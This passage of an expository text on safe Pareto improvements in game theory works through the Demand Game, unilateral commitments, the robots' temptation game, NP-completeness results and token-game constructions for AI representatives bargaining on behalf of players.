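In the meeting example, the Pareto-optimal outcomes are slot 1, slot 2 and lotteries between them. Each owner's minimum payoff across these outcomes is 1.

To secure it, each player adds some outcomes to its acceptable set. Suppose the programs would otherwise end at outcome a. Player i then adds every outcome that gives the other player j exactly the larger of m_j and u_j(a), and gives i at least the larger of m_i and u_i(a). When the assistants fail to agree, the first owner adds the outcomes from (1, 1) to (3, 1), and the second adds those from (1, 1) to (1, 3). Both sets now contain (1, 1), which the assistants can reach by meeting in slot 3.

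This fallback is meant to preserve the first owner's bargaining position. It gives the second owner 1, the same as accepting slot 1, so the second owner gains nothing by holding out for it. If the first owner instead offered a coin toss between slots 1 and 2, worth 2 to each owner, the second owner would have a good reason to refuse slot 1.

The theorem assumes the following:

- A program that does not announce sets responds to one that does exactly as it would to the default inside it. This has to hold for the programs the players consider possible and for those they choose.
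- Each player is certain that if it makes the additions above, the other player's set will either stay the same or gain some of the outcomes just added.
- If the overlap gains outcomes that are at least as good for everyone as the one the rule would have selected, the rule's new selection is no worse for anyone.
- The players have a continuous range of outcomes available, for instance because they can use joint lotteries.

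Under these assumptions, take any subjective equilibrium in which some player i gets less than m_i. If all players make the additions, the result is also a subjective equilibrium with the same beliefs, and every player i gets at least m_i. As before, this requires indifferent players to choose the larger set. The guarantee applies to the payoffs players actually receive, even if their forecasts of each other's programs were wrong.

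In general, players cannot be guaranteed more than the Pareto meet minimum. DiGiovanni and colleagues consider players who renegotiate for any fixed number of rounds and improve on the previous outcome in every round. Each player may offer only tiny concessions because they believe the other will eventually concede almost everything. For some beliefs that satisfy the assumptions, the players end up barely above the Pareto meet minimum.

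The guaranteed minimum depends on the game. In the reduced Demand Game it is 0 for each country, the payoff from yielding, so the theorem rules out war. In the full Demand Game it is −5, which is worse than war. This is because invading an unarmed neighbour gives the neighbour −5 and is Pareto-optimal, since no other outcome gives the invader as much as 5. The theorem is therefore useful to the parliaments only if they can first exclude such invasions from the game.

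### Conditions that remain unsettled

DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé did this work at the Center on Long-Term Risk, whose 2026 agenda treats several of their conditions as open questions. One condition is that the players commit independently. A player who can announce its commitment first may hope to influence what the others choose, and advanced AI systems might respond to the reasoning behind a commitment as well as to its content. The Center has unpublished work suggesting that the core of the argument holds without this condition, but says it still needs to check this more precisely.

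The conditions on beliefs are also in doubt, partly because of a flaw in the second construction. A footnote in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* explains that a program with the additions offers its fallback to any program that announces sets, however hard that program bargains. In the meeting example, the second owner might have accepted slot 1 for fear of getting nothing. With a fallback worth 1 available either way, it loses nothing by refusing, and if it refuses, the first owner gets 1 instead of 3. This would violate the assumption that the other player's set never shrinks in response to the additions. The obvious repair is to offer the fallback only to players who do not bargain harder because of it. The Center expects this to be straightforward but has not formally confirmed that it works.

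A later summary from the Center on Long-Term Risk lists obstacles that could lead an agent to opt out of SPIs, including signalling aggressiveness, the incentive to make higher demands, and the selection problem.

Finally, the players must be able to verify how each other's programs would have responded to programs that nobody submitted. Otherwise, Bobbesia could not tell whether Aliceland had raised its demands because Bobbesia was willing to renegotiate. The Center on Long-Term Risk plans to study whether a player could avoid this requirement by giving a representative new goals and delegating to it fully. The other players might then have to verify only those goals.

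## Improvements that need only one player to commit

Improvements in the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Demand Game require both players to commit, since a player who cooperates or disarms alone is worse off. In some other games, one player's commitment is enough.

Oesterheld and Conitzer call a subset game unilateral if it changes only one player's actions and utilities. In symbols, G′ = (A′, u′) is a unilateral subset game of G = (A, u) if there is a player i such that

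A′_j = A_j and u′_j = u_j for every player j other than i.

A unilateral SPI is a unilateral subset game that is also an SPI. Only player i must give a representative binding instructions that the others can see. The other players can tell their representatives to play as usual, or choose their own actions after seeing player i's instructions.

### A promise to refrain

In the Simple Temptation Game, Player 1 chooses between T (give in to temptation) and R (refrain), and Player 2 chooses between C and F. In the larger game below, C means controlling a shared resource tightly and F means giving free access to it.

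| | C | F |
|---|---|---|
| **T** | 1, 2 | 5, 1 |
| **R** | 0, 0 | 4, 4 |

T strictly dominates R for Player 1, yielding 1 instead of 0 against C and 5 instead of 4 against F. Once R is eliminated, Player 2 prefers C, so the default is (T, C), with payoffs of 1 and 2. If Player 1 instead commits its representative to R, Player 2 prefers F, and the outcome is (R, F), with payoffs of 4 and 4.

The proof needs only Assumption 1, which concerns dominated actions. Both the original game and the new one reduce to a single outcome, so (T, C) in the first corresponds to (R, F) in the second. Player 1 gains 3 and Player 2 gains 2, so the change is a strict SPI.

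Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that this example doesn't need the theory of SPIs. If Player 1 moved first and Player 2 could see the move, Player 1 would expect Player 2 to answer T with C and R with F, and would choose R for its own benefit.

Player 1 gives up an action here but keeps its own utilities. Sauerberg and Oesterheld call this disarmament. They describe a more complicated game in which disarmament by one player is an SPI, but a promise by that player to replace its action once the default is known is not.

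### Two robots and two projects

The Complicated Temptation Game adds a choice that players cannot settle by dominance. Each of two players deploys a robot, which works on either Project 1 or Project 2. Player 1 prefers Project 1 and Player 2 prefers Project 2, but the robots are more effective when they work on the same project.

They also share a resource, which Robot 2 manages. Robot 2 can control Robot 1's access tightly (C), for instance by making it demonstrate a need for the resource, or give it relatively free access (F). Tight control makes both robots less efficient. Robot 1 can try to steal as much of the resource as possible for other purposes (T) or use it as Robot 2 intends (R). Each robot's action combines a letter with the number of a project:

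| | C1 | C2 | F1 | F2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **T1** (steal) | 4, 2 | 1, 1 | 6, 0 | 6, 0 |
| **T2** (steal) | 1, 1 | 2, 4 | 6, 0 | 6, 0 |
| **R1** (refrain) | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 5, 3 | 2, 2 |
| **R2** (refrain) | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 3, 2 | 3, 5 |

(A December 2021 draft by Oesterheld and Conitzer has the two projects the other way round.)

T1 and T2 each strictly dominate both R1 and R2, so Robot 1 steals. Given this, C1 and C2 each strictly dominate both F1 and F2, so Robot 2 controls access. This leaves the four outcomes at the top left, where neither project dominates the other for either robot. Both robots choosing the same project is an equilibrium, but they may choose different projects and get 1 each.

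### Why a bare promise is not safe

Suppose Player 1 only forbids its robot to steal. Robot 2 then has no reason to control access, because F1 and F2 strictly dominate C1 and C2 against a robot that refrains. The four outcomes at the bottom right remain:

| | F1 | F2 |
|---|---|---|
| **R1** | 5, 3 | 2, 2 |
| **R2** | 3, 2 | 3, 5 |

Each of these outcomes is better for both players than the one in which the robots choose the same projects but fight over the resource. However, the promise also changes Robot 1's incentives when choosing a project. By default, choosing Project 2 alone and choosing Project 1 alone are each worth 1 to Player 1. With the promise, choosing Project 2 alone is worth 3, while choosing Project 1 alone is worth only 2.

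This can change Robot 1's decision. If it thinks Robot 2 will choose Project 1 with probability q, then in the original game it expects 4q + (1 − q) from Project 1 and q + 2(1 − q) from Project 2, so it prefers Project 1 when q exceeds 1/4. After the bare promise, it expects 5q + 2(1 − q) from Project 1 and 3 from Project 2, so it prefers Project 1 only when q exceeds 1/3. A robot that puts q at 0.3 would switch from Project 1 to Project 2. If Robot 2 chooses Project 1 in both games, Player 1's payoff falls from 4 to 3.

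Player 2 could also lose. If the robots would have met on Project 2 by default but meet on Project 1 after the promise, Player 2 gets 3 instead of 4. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention this worry. Based on the calculation above, the new payoffs seem to push Robot 1 towards Project 2 instead, but the players cannot count on that when they don't know how the robots settle such choices.

### Restoring the original choice

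Player 1 can remove the problem by also changing what its robot values. It restricts the robot to R1 and R2 and tells it to value each combination of projects as it would have valued the same combination with stealing and tight control:

- 4 for (R1, F1), as for (T1, C1);
- 1 for (R1, F2), as for (T1, C2);
- 1 for (R2, F1), as for (T2, C1);
- 2 for (R2, F2), as for (T2, C2).

All other utilities stay as they were, which gives this game:

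| | C1 | C2 | F1 | F2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **R1** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 4, 3 | 1, 2 |
| **R2** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 2 | 2, 5 |

Robot 2 still has all four actions and Player 2's true payoffs. As before, F1 and F2 strictly dominate C1 and C2, so the right half of the table is the reduced game. Replacing T with R and C with F maps the reduced original game onto this one. Robot 1's payoffs match, and each of Robot 2's payoffs is higher by 1 (3, 2, 2 and 5 instead of 2, 1, 1 and 4). The two reduced games are therefore isomorphic, with λ = 1 for both players, c = 0 for Player 1 and c = −1 for Player 2.

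By Assumption 2, the robots then choose the same projects as they would have by default. It remains to compare the players' own payoffs:

| Default outcome | New outcome | Default payoffs | New payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| (T1, C1) | (R1, F1) | 4, 2 | 5, 3 |
| (T1, C2) | (R1, F2) | 1, 1 | 2, 2 |
| (T2, C1) | (R2, F1) | 1, 1 | 3, 2 |
| (T2, C2) | (R2, F2) | 2, 4 | 3, 5 |

Both players gain in every row. The change is therefore a strict SPI, and only Player 1 has had to commit.

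Player 2 must still be able to verify the commitment. If Robot 2 gave free access and Robot 1 stole, Player 1 would get 6 and Player 2 would get 0. Player 2 also needs to know that Robot 1 has the reassigned utilities, because a robot that refrains from stealing but follows Player 1's true payoffs plays the game created by the bare promise.

### Why not commit to the most profitable action?

If only Player 1 can commit, it may seem odd for Player 1 to care whether Player 2 gains. In a Stackelberg game, a leader commits to a strategy, and the other players observe it and respond. Finding the leader's best commitment is an established computational problem. *Computing Optimal Commitments to Strategies and Outcome-Conditional Utility Transfers* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2024) extends it to leaders who can also promise payments that depend on the outcome.

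In the Complicated Temptation Game, Player 1 could commit its robot to R1. Robot 2's best response would then be F1, which would give Player 1 a payoff of 5. The SPI gives Player 1 at most 5, and only 2 or 3 if the robots don't both choose Project 1.

Player 1 can do even better by randomizing. Suppose Player 1 commits its robot to play T1 with a probability just under 3/5 and R1 otherwise. F1 is still Robot 2's best response, because it earns slightly more than 3 × 2/5 = 1.2, while C1 earns slightly less than 2 × 3/5 = 1.2. Player 1's expected payoff is then almost 5.6, and Player 2's is only slightly more than 1.2.

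Oesterheld and Conitzer accept that the Stackelberg approach is appropriate in many cases. But they argue that the leader often can't assume the other players will choose their best response, because they may retaliate if a commitment forces an unfair result on them. After a commitment to R1, for example, Robot 2 could still control access tightly, which would leave both players with 0.

The main evidence is the Ultimatum Game. One player proposes how to split a sum of money, and the other accepts or rejects the proposal. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything. A second player who cared only about money and had no way to commit would accept even a tiny share, so the first player would offer only that. In experiments, however, people often split the money equally.

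Oesterheld and Conitzer describe several ways a policy of retaliation could arise. The other players may be able to commit to punishing "commitment trickery" that clearly leaves them worse off, even if they can't make the detailed commitments that an SPI requires. They may also have such a commitment already, as people with a strong sense of fairness or a desire for revenge seem to. Players who can't commit at all may want a reputation for resisting coercion, but a reputation for accepting SPIs is useful.

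Whether the SPI is better for Player 1 than a commitment to R1 depends on how likely the commitment is to provoke retaliation. If Player 1 puts that probability at r, the commitment is worth 5(1 − r). If the robots would have met on Project 2, the SPI is worth 3 to Player 1, so it is better when r exceeds 2/5. The SPI never gives Player 1 less than 2, so when r exceeds 3/5, it is better whatever the robots would have done. When r is below 3/5, a selfish leader may still prefer R1.

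The experiments also don't show whether Player 2 would see R1 as unfair. In the Ultimatum Game, anyone can see that an offer is low. But a commitment to R1 gives Player 2 a payoff of 3, which is worse than the default only if both robots would have chosen Project 2, and neither player knows whether they would have, so Player 2 might retaliate against a commitment that helped it. The SPI avoids this dispute because Player 2 gains in every case.

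Committing to R2 would give Player 2 a payoff of 5, more than any default outcome does, but Player 1 would get 3 instead of 4 if the default was (T1, C1). Player 1 could also toss a fair coin in public and commit to R1 or R2 depending on the result. Each player would then get 5 or 3 with equal probability, which averages 4, and no default outcome gives either player more than 4. For players who judge a fair coin toss by its average, this commitment is safe without any assumption about isomorphic games.

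The coin toss works here only because refraining adds so much. If every payoff at the bottom right of the original table were 1/2 lower, the toss would be worth 3.5 to each player, less than the 4 a player gets by default when both robots choose that player's favourite project. The SPI would still work, because both players would gain in all four rows.

### What the other player's payoffs must look like

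Player 1 can give its robot whatever utilities make the two games match, and its own true payoffs only have to be at least as high as before. Player 2's utilities have to match without any adjustment, so the formula for isomorphic games has to hold with Player 2's true utility function on both sides:

u_2(a) = λ_2 u_2(Φ(a)) + c_2.

This is a demanding condition. In the robots' game, the two outcomes in which the players choose different projects must still give Player 2 equal payoffs after the change. Player 2's gain from meeting on Project 2 instead of choosing different projects must also be three times its gain from meeting on Project 1. The payoffs 3, 2, 2 and 5 meet both requirements, since 5 − 2 is three times 3 − 2.

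Making one outcome better for Player 2 can destroy the improvement. Suppose (R2, F2) were worth 6 to Player 2 instead of 5. Let p be the probability Robot 2 assigns to Robot 1 choosing Project 1. By default, Robot 2 prefers Project 1 when p exceeds 3/4, but in the new game p would have to exceed 4/5. If p were 0.78, Robot 2 would switch to Project 2. The default outcome (T1, C1) could then become (R1, F2), reducing Player 1's payoff from 4 to 2. If Player 2 could also commit, it could tell Robot 2 to value (R2, F2) at 5, and the games would match again.

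The condition does not apply when dominance alone leaves a single outcome in each game, as in the Simple Temptation Game. In that case, the new outcome only needs to be at least as good for both players as the old one.

In the Demand Game, the only unilateral SPI for either country is to leave play unchanged. If only Aliceland changes its instructions, Bobbesia still arms, so Aliceland has to arm too or get −5. That leaves only the four armed outcomes. None of them is at least as good for both countries as all the others, so a safe change has to match the four old outcomes one-to-one with the same four outcomes. The three without war must each be matched with themselves, because any exchange would make one country worse off, and so war must be matched with war.

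Even when a game does have a unilateral SPI, finding it can be as hard computationally as finding one that needs commitments from everybody.

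## Which games admit an improvement using only their own strategies

The players can choose from infinitely many subset games, because they can assign their representatives any utilities they like. But to find out whether a game has a strict SPI, they only need to check the finitely many ways of replacing some of its actions with others.

### The existence condition

Let A_i be player i's actions in the full game, and R_i those that survive in the reduced game. Under the two standard assumptions, the game has a strict SPI if there are one-to-one maps Φ_i from R_i to A_i, one for each player, such that

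u(Φ(a)) ≥ u(a) for every outcome a of the reduced game,

and some player gets strictly more in at least one of these outcomes. Here Φ(a) is the outcome in which every player i plays Φ_i(a_i), the replacement for its old action. "One-to-one" means that no two of a player's actions have the same replacement.

Given such maps, the players restrict their representatives to the replacement actions and set u′(Φ(a)) = u(a), so that the representatives value each new outcome as they would have valued the outcome it replaces. The new game is then the reduced game with its actions renamed, so Assumption 2 applies. Sauerberg and Oesterheld call the result a utility-function SPI.

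The condition is also necessary for any SPI that follows from the two assumptions by composition and inversion. Every step in such a proof removes a dominated action, restores one, or moves between isomorphic games. These steps can change only the action names and the payoff scale of the reduced game. The reduced new game must therefore match the reduced original game action for action, and in a subset game all the matching actions come from the original game.

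Using the uninformative correspondence as well gives the players another way to improve. If some outcome of the full game is at least as good for every player as every outcome of the reduced game, they can instruct their representatives to play it. They can check for such an outcome in one pass through the payoff table.

### Searching the Demand Game

In the Demand Game, DM and RM survive for each country. Aliceland can replace DM with any of its four actions and RM with any of the other three, which makes 12 maps. Bobbesia also has 12, so there are 144 pairs of maps to check.

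Most of the 144 pairs fail for the same reason. Every action that Aliceland's map uses occurs with every action that Bobbesia's map uses in some outcome. If one action is armed and the other is not, the unarmed country gets −5, less than in any default outcome. So either both countries must use only armed actions or both must use only unarmed ones, which leaves 8 pairs.

The outcome (DM, RM) settles most of what remains. It is worth 2 to Aliceland, and apart from invasions of an unarmed neighbour, only (DM, RM) and (DL, RL) are worth that much to it. Aliceland's replacement for DM must therefore be a demand, and Bobbesia's replacement for RM must be a refusal to demand. The outcome (RM, DM) settles the other two actions in the same way. Only two pairs of maps pass:

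| Aliceland's map | Bobbesia's map | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| DM → DM, RM → RM | DM → DM, RM → RM | Nothing changes |
| DM → DL, RM → RL | DM → DL, RM → RL | War becomes a clash of unarmed leaders |

The second pair gives the DL–RL instructions. As Oesterheld and Conitzer note, the Demand Game has no other non-trivial SPI.

### Why the players need dominated actions

Suppose that a game has no strictly dominated actions. The reduced game is then the whole game, so each Φ_i is a one-to-one map from a finite set to itself. Such a map only rearranges the set, and Φ therefore only rearranges the game's outcomes. For every player i,

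Σ_a u_i(Φ(a)) = Σ_a u_i(a),

because both sums contain the same payoffs in a different order. But for the change to be safe, no term on the left can be smaller than the matching term on the right. If any term were larger, the left-hand sum would be larger too. All the terms are therefore equal, and nobody gains anything.

If Aliceland and Bobbesia could not disarm, for example, they would be left with the reduced game. Three of its outcomes are better for both countries than war, but each of these must stay as it is. The countries cannot replace war with (RM, RM) without also replacing another outcome with one that is worse for one of them.

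The argument does not cover an order to play a single outcome that is best for everybody. In a Stag Hunt where both players get 8 from (H, H) and less from any other outcome, they can order (H, H) even though neither action is dominated. Sauerberg and Oesterheld find that payments between players also sometimes make an SPI possible when dominance removes no actions.

A strict utility-function SPI must therefore use some action that the representatives would never play by default. At least two players must use such actions. Suppose only player i does, replacing a_i with the dominated action d, while the others keep their surviving actions. For the change to be safe, d must give player i at least as much utility as a_i against everything the others might play. But some surviving action c gives player i strictly more than d in every such case. Then c strictly dominates a_i, so a_i could not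 have been in the reduced game. If the others swap their surviving actions around, a slightly longer argument leads to the same contradiction.

The useful dominated actions are therefore those that are bad for each player individually but good for the players when taken together. Examples are cooperating in the Prisoner's Dilemma and leaving the army at home in the Demand Game. In the robots' game, only Player 1 had to commit to give up stealing, but this worked because it led Robot 2 to give free access, which it would never have done by default.

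The game must also have enough of these actions, with payoffs in the right pattern. Aliceland had too few of them once it gained a second invasion route.

### How hard the search is

Oesterheld and Conitzer state the search as a decision problem. Given a game's payoff table, the problem is to decide whether a chain of steps, each using Assumption 1, its inverse or Assumption 2, can lead from the game to a subset game such that the combined correspondence leaves nobody worse off. The subset game must not reduce to the same game as the original. In the strict version, some player must also gain in at least one outcome of the reduced game. There is also a unilateral version.

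Their Theorem 9 shows that all these versions are NP-complete, even for two players. A problem is in NP if every "yes" answer has a short proof that a computer can check quickly. Here the proof is the set of maps, which a computer can check by comparing payoffs in each outcome. As with co-NP-complete problems, no polynomial-time algorithm solves an NP-complete problem unless P = NP. The result still holds if every player must gain or if the players may merge duplicate actions.

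Checking every map soon becomes impractical. If two players each have 20 actions, 10 of which survive, then each player has 20 × 19 × … × 11, or about 670 billion, maps, and there are about 4.5 × 10²³ pairs of maps.

Proposition 10 shows that the search stays manageable when the reduced game has few actions. Let m be the number of actions in the full game, summed over all players, and l the same total for the reduced game. The problem can be solved in time O(m^l), meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than m^l. Each of the l surviving actions has at most m possible replacements, so there are at most m^l combinations. In the Demand Game, m is 8 and l is 4, which gives a bound of 4,096, well above the 144 pairs that exist.

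For fixed l, this bound is polynomial in m. With four surviving actions, doubling the size of the full game multiplies the bound by 16. Two countries with hundreds of foolish options could therefore still search them all, provided that each has only a few sensible ones.

Theorem 9 concerns the worst case, so it does not imply that a typical negotiation produces a hard table. It also does not establish how long the best algorithm would take on hard tables. Players may want a list of all SPIs so that they can bargain over which to adopt, but Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that a game can have exponentially many SPIs, in which case writing them down one by one takes too long.

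### Hiding a graph in a payoff table

Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that the problem is hard by showing that it contains another hard problem, subgraph isomorphism. A graph is a set of points, some of which are joined by lines. Subgraph isomorphism is the problem of deciding whether a small graph fits inside a large one, meaning that each point of the small graph can be assigned to a different point of the large one so that joined points stay joined. One example is deciding whether a social network contains fifty people who all know each other.

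The proof uses payoff tables to represent the two graphs. In an example with two players who can both commit, a graph has points x, y and z, and lines x–y and y–z. Each player picks a point. Player 1 wants to pick the same point as Player 2, and Player 2 wants to pick a different one. If they pick different points, both do better when a line joins them.

| | x | y | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| **x** | 6, 0 | 2, 4 | 0, 2 |
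| **y** | 2, 4 | 6, 0 | 2, 4 |
| **z** | 0, 2 | 2, 4 | 6, 0 |

Neither player has a strictly dominated action, because Player 1's best reply to each point is that same point, and Player 2 never gains by moving to the point Player 1 has picked.

The large graph has points p, q, r and s, and lines p–q, q–r and r–s. Its table follows the same pattern, with 1 added to every payoff:

| | p | q | r | s |
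|---|---|---|---|---|
| **p** | 7, 1 | 3, 5 | 1, 3 | 1, 3 |
| **q** | 3, 5 | 7, 1 | 3, 5 | 1, 3 |
| **r** | 1, 3 | 3, 5 | 7, 1 | 3, 5 |
| **s** | 1, 3 | 1, 3 | 3, 5 | 7, 1 |

In the full game, each player can pick any of the seven points. If one player picks from the small graph and the other from the large one, the first gets 10 and the second gets −10, so every point of the small graph strictly dominates every point of the large one, just as arming dominates not arming in the Demand Game. The small table is therefore the reduced game.

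A strict SPI has to move both players to the large graph. If their maps used points from both graphs, somebody would get −10 in some outcome, and rearranging the small graph's own points cannot help anyone. The payoffs then restrict the maps in two ways:

- The outcome (x, x) is worth 6 to Player 1, and in the large table only outcomes where both players pick the same point are worth that much. Both players' maps must therefore send x to the same point, and likewise y and z.
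- The outcome (x, y) is worth 2 and 4. Its replacement must be worth at least as much to each player, so a line must join the two new points. Two points without a line between them, such as x and z, can go to any two different points.

These are exactly the conditions for fitting the small graph into the large one. Sending x to p, y to q and z to r meets them, and each player then gets 1 more in all nine outcomes. Without the line q–r, no point of the large graph would have two neighbours, so no point could replace y and the game would have no strict SPI. Ordering a single outcome would not help either, because no outcome gives Player 1 at least 6 and Player 2 at least 4.

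One can quickly write out such a table for any two graphs, so a fast way of finding SPIs would also be a fast way of solving subgraph isomorphism, and therefore every other problem in NP.

### Games without a full payoff table

These results assume that the input lists every payoff. Large games often have a much shorter description, such as a formula or a computer program that calculates the payoffs. A computation that is fast relative to the size of the full list can be very slow relative to the size of the shorter description.

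Oesterheld and Conitzer cite work by Gabarró, García and Serna on how hard it is to decide whether two games are isomorphic. For payoff tables, it is as hard as deciding whether two graphs are the same apart from the names of their points. For games described by weighted logical formulas, it is as hard as the corresponding problem for logical circuits, which is probably harder than the graph problem. Oesterheld and Conitzer suspect that finding SPIs also becomes harder for games described this way, and is perhaps complete for the complexity class Σ₂ᵖ. Solving a problem in this class means deciding whether some choice withstands every possible challenge. Here, the choice would be a set of maps, and a challenge would be an outcome that leaves some player worse off. A short description can define an enormous game, which may have too many outcomes to check one by one.

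The NP-hardness result also applies to any format into which two-player tables can be translated efficiently, such as game trees, which show the order of moves. In some formats, even removing strictly dominated actions is hard.

### Promising not to use certain actions

For a utility-function SPI, the players have to show each other their representatives' utility functions. In *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld look for SPIs that need only disarmament, a promise not to use certain actions. Others can check afterwards whether a player kept the promise, so a court or the threat of losing reputation can enforce it. Disarmament also works for people who play the game themselves.

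Disarmament leaves all utilities unchanged, so the players cannot adjust the payoffs to make two games match. After reduction, the new game must therefore be either an improved copy of the old one under the players' true payoffs or a simple SPI, as when both players give up defecting in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The Demand Game allows neither, because banning armies without changing the payoffs removes the original dilemma, and no single outcome gives both countries at least the 2 that each might have received by default.

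Sauerberg and Oesterheld's main example is the contract negotiation between Alice and Bob. Each makes a low, medium or high demand. A high demand pays off if the other side's demand is low, but the talks fail if the other side's demand is medium or high. By default, Alice also adds loopholes and Bob insists on a simple contract.

Now suppose Alice promises their friends that she will not add loopholes, and the shame of breaking her word would outweigh the gain. Bob can then accept a complicated contract, which is more flexible and so better for both. Each cell shows the payoffs before and after the promise, with Alice choosing the row:

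| | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Low** | 3, 3 → 4, 4 | 3, 4 → 4, 5 | 2, 6 → 3, 7 |
| **Medium** | 4, 3 → 5, 4 | 4, 4 → 5, 5 | 1, 1 → 2, 2 |
| **High** | 6, 2 → 7, 3 | 1, 1 → 2, 2 | 1, 1 → 2, 2 |

Both players gain exactly 1 in every cell. The two games are therefore isomorphic, and the promise is a strict SPI that only Alice has to commit to. (The published table needs a small correction for this to follow. It makes Bob indifferent between simple and complicated contracts once the loopholes are gone, so strict dominance does not remove the simple ones. Lowering Bob's payoff from simple contracts by 1 in those cases solves the problem.)

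### Finding a promise and checking one

Such a neat match is unusual. In the robots' game, promising not to steal changed the choice between the projects, and Player 1 had to correct this by changing its robot's utilities. With disarmament, a player can correct a mismatch only by giving up more actions.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld prove that deciding whether a game has any disarmament SPI is NP-complete, even with two players, only one of whom may disarm. Their full proof uses a game in which Player 1 can give in to temptation or refrain, and Player 2 can be defensive or permissive. For disarming to achieve anything, Player 1 must give up every tempting action, after which Player 2 becomes permissive. But the players also make another choice, and refraining may leave them with too many options there. Player 1 must also give up some of these options, so that what remains is a copy of the default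 game. Choosing which ones to give up amounts to finding one game inside another, much like finding a small graph inside a larger one.

To check a particular promise, the players can quickly reduce the games with and without it and compare every new outcome with every old one. The difficult part is telling whether the two reduced games are isomorphic when the correspondence between their actions isn't given. Sauerberg and Oesterheld prove that this problem is equivalent to graph isomorphism, the problem of deciding whether two graphs are the same apart from the names of their points. A polynomial-time algorithm for either problem would give one for the other.

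The equivalence holds even with two players, one of whom gives up a single action. Removing one action can change the whole reduced game if that action dominates many others. In the proof, Player 1 has an action that dominates a block of alternatives. The game reduces to one block while this action is available, but once it is removed, the eliminations run in the other direction and leave a different block. Giving up the action is an SPI exactly when the two blocks contain isomorphic games.

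Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) describe graph isomorphism as commonly believed to be neither solvable in polynomial time nor NP-complete. If that is right, checking a promise is easier than finding one, but still not easy in the worst case.

Both results also hold if we ask only whether a promise by Player 1 is guaranteed to make Player 1 better off, regardless of what happens to Player 2. If there is a fixed limit on how many actions the players may give up, the number of permitted promises grows only polynomially with the size of the game. The players can then check them all, so finding a suitable promise is no harder than checking one, up to a polynomial factor.

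## Which games admit an improvement when each outcome can be replaced separately

If Aliceland and Bobbesia could not disarm, they would have only the four armed outcomes, and rearranging those cannot help both of them. But the parliaments might still want to tell their commissions to decide as usual, then call off the war if both decide to invade. Oesterheld and Conitzer study such instructions, which replace one outcome and leave the others unchanged.

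### Choosing tokens

The players invent new actions, called tokens, that do nothing by themselves. They assign a lottery over the outcomes of the original game to each combination of tokens. The representatives then choose tokens at the same time, and the players carry out the lottery assigned to that combination.

Oesterheld and Conitzer call this a perfect-coordination token game. It consists of a set T of token outcomes, the utilities u′ that the representatives must assign to them, and the average payoffs w(t) that the original players get from each token outcome t. The players can choose any u′ they like, but w(t) has to belong to

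C(G) = { Σ_a p_a u(a) : p_a ≥ 0 for every a, and Σ_a p_a = 1 },

the set of average payoffs that some lottery over the outcomes of G produces. The lotteries can be joint, so a single coin toss may decide which country invades and which yields. The token game is a perfect-coordination SPI if w(Π(T, u′)) ≥ u(Π(G)) with certainty.

For the two-action Demand Game, the parliaments could use tokens D̂ and R̂ as follows:

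| Tokens chosen | Commissions' payoffs | What the countries then do | Countries' payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| (R̂, R̂) | 1, 1 | (RM, RM) | 1, 1 |
| (R̂, D̂) | 0, 2 | (RM, DM) | 0, 2 |
| (D̂, R̂) | 2, 0 | (DM, RM) | 2, 0 |
| (D̂, D̂) | −3, −3 | (RM, RM) | 1, 1 |

The commissions' payoffs match those of the original game, so by Assumption 2 they choose D̂ where they would have chosen DM, and R̂ where they would have chosen RM. Both countries gain 4 if there would have been a war, and otherwise nothing changes.

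Two of the token outcomes lead to (RM, RM). They could not share a result if players had to build the new game from their own strategies, because different old outcomes would then need different replacements. Tokens also remove the problem that arose when Aliceland had a second invasion route and too few unarmed actions to match, because the parliaments can invent as many tokens as they need.

### The existence condition

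Suppose some outcome a might occur by default, and a lottery in C(G) is at least as good as a for everyone and better for someone. The players can make a token copy of the reduced game, translate the copy of a into that lottery, and translate every other token outcome into the outcome it copies. Nobody is worse off, and somebody gains if a would have occurred, so this is a strict SPI. If the reduced game has symmetries, the representatives may match its outcomes with the tokens in an unexpected way. This is still safe, because outcomes that a symmetry exchanges have the same payoffs. To be sure of a gain, the players can improve all the outcomes that have the same payoffs as a.

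Conversely, suppose every outcome that might occur is Pareto-optimal in C(G). An SPI must give each player at least the default payoff, but no lottery can give one player more than that without giving another less. Every player therefore gets exactly the default payoff, so no SPI is strict.

A strict perfect-coordination SPI exists exactly when some outcome that might occur is not Pareto-optimal among the feasible lotteries. Games in which one player's gain is always the other's loss have no such outcome. Most games with a damaging conflict do have one, provided that the conflict might happen.

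Including lotteries in the comparison matters. If (RM, RM) were worth 0.9 to each country instead of 1, no single outcome would be better for both, but a coin toss between (DM, RM) and (RM, DM) would give each an average payoff of 1. The parliaments could then improve on (RM, RM) as well as on war, if they judge a coin toss by its average payoff.

The players can test an outcome with payoffs y by solving a linear program, a type of optimization problem for which fast methods exist. They choose probabilities p_a to

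maximize Σ_i (Σ_a p_a u_i(a) − y_i)

subject to p_a ≥ 0 for every a, Σ_a p_a = 1, and Σ_a p_a u_i(a) ≥ y_i for every player i.

The maximum is the largest total gain that a lottery can produce without making anyone worse off. For war it is 8, because the best feasible total is 2 and the total from war is −6. For (DM, RM) it is 0, which means the outcome is Pareto-optimal.

The players can determine whether a strict SPI exists by solving one such program for each possible outcome. Oesterheld and Conitzer's Proposition 12 shows that, under Assumption 2 and given a list of the outcomes that might occur, this takes polynomial time. The corresponding problem with the players' own strategies is NP-complete because all the replacements have to fit together, whereas here the players can consider each outcome separately. If they don't know exactly which outcomes might occur, they can treat every outcome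 in the reduced game as possible. At worst, they improve an outcome that would never have happened.

### More freedom, more to disagree about

The Demand Game has only one non-trivial SPI when the countries use their own strategies. Tokens let them replace war with any division (t, 2 − t) for t between 0 and 2. Aliceland prefers t = 2, which gives it the desert whenever the two clash. Bobbesia would then get 0, which is still better than the −3 it gets from war, so this is also an SPI. Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest that players in a symmetric game may settle on a symmetric SPI, here (1, 1). An asymmetric game may have no such obvious choice.

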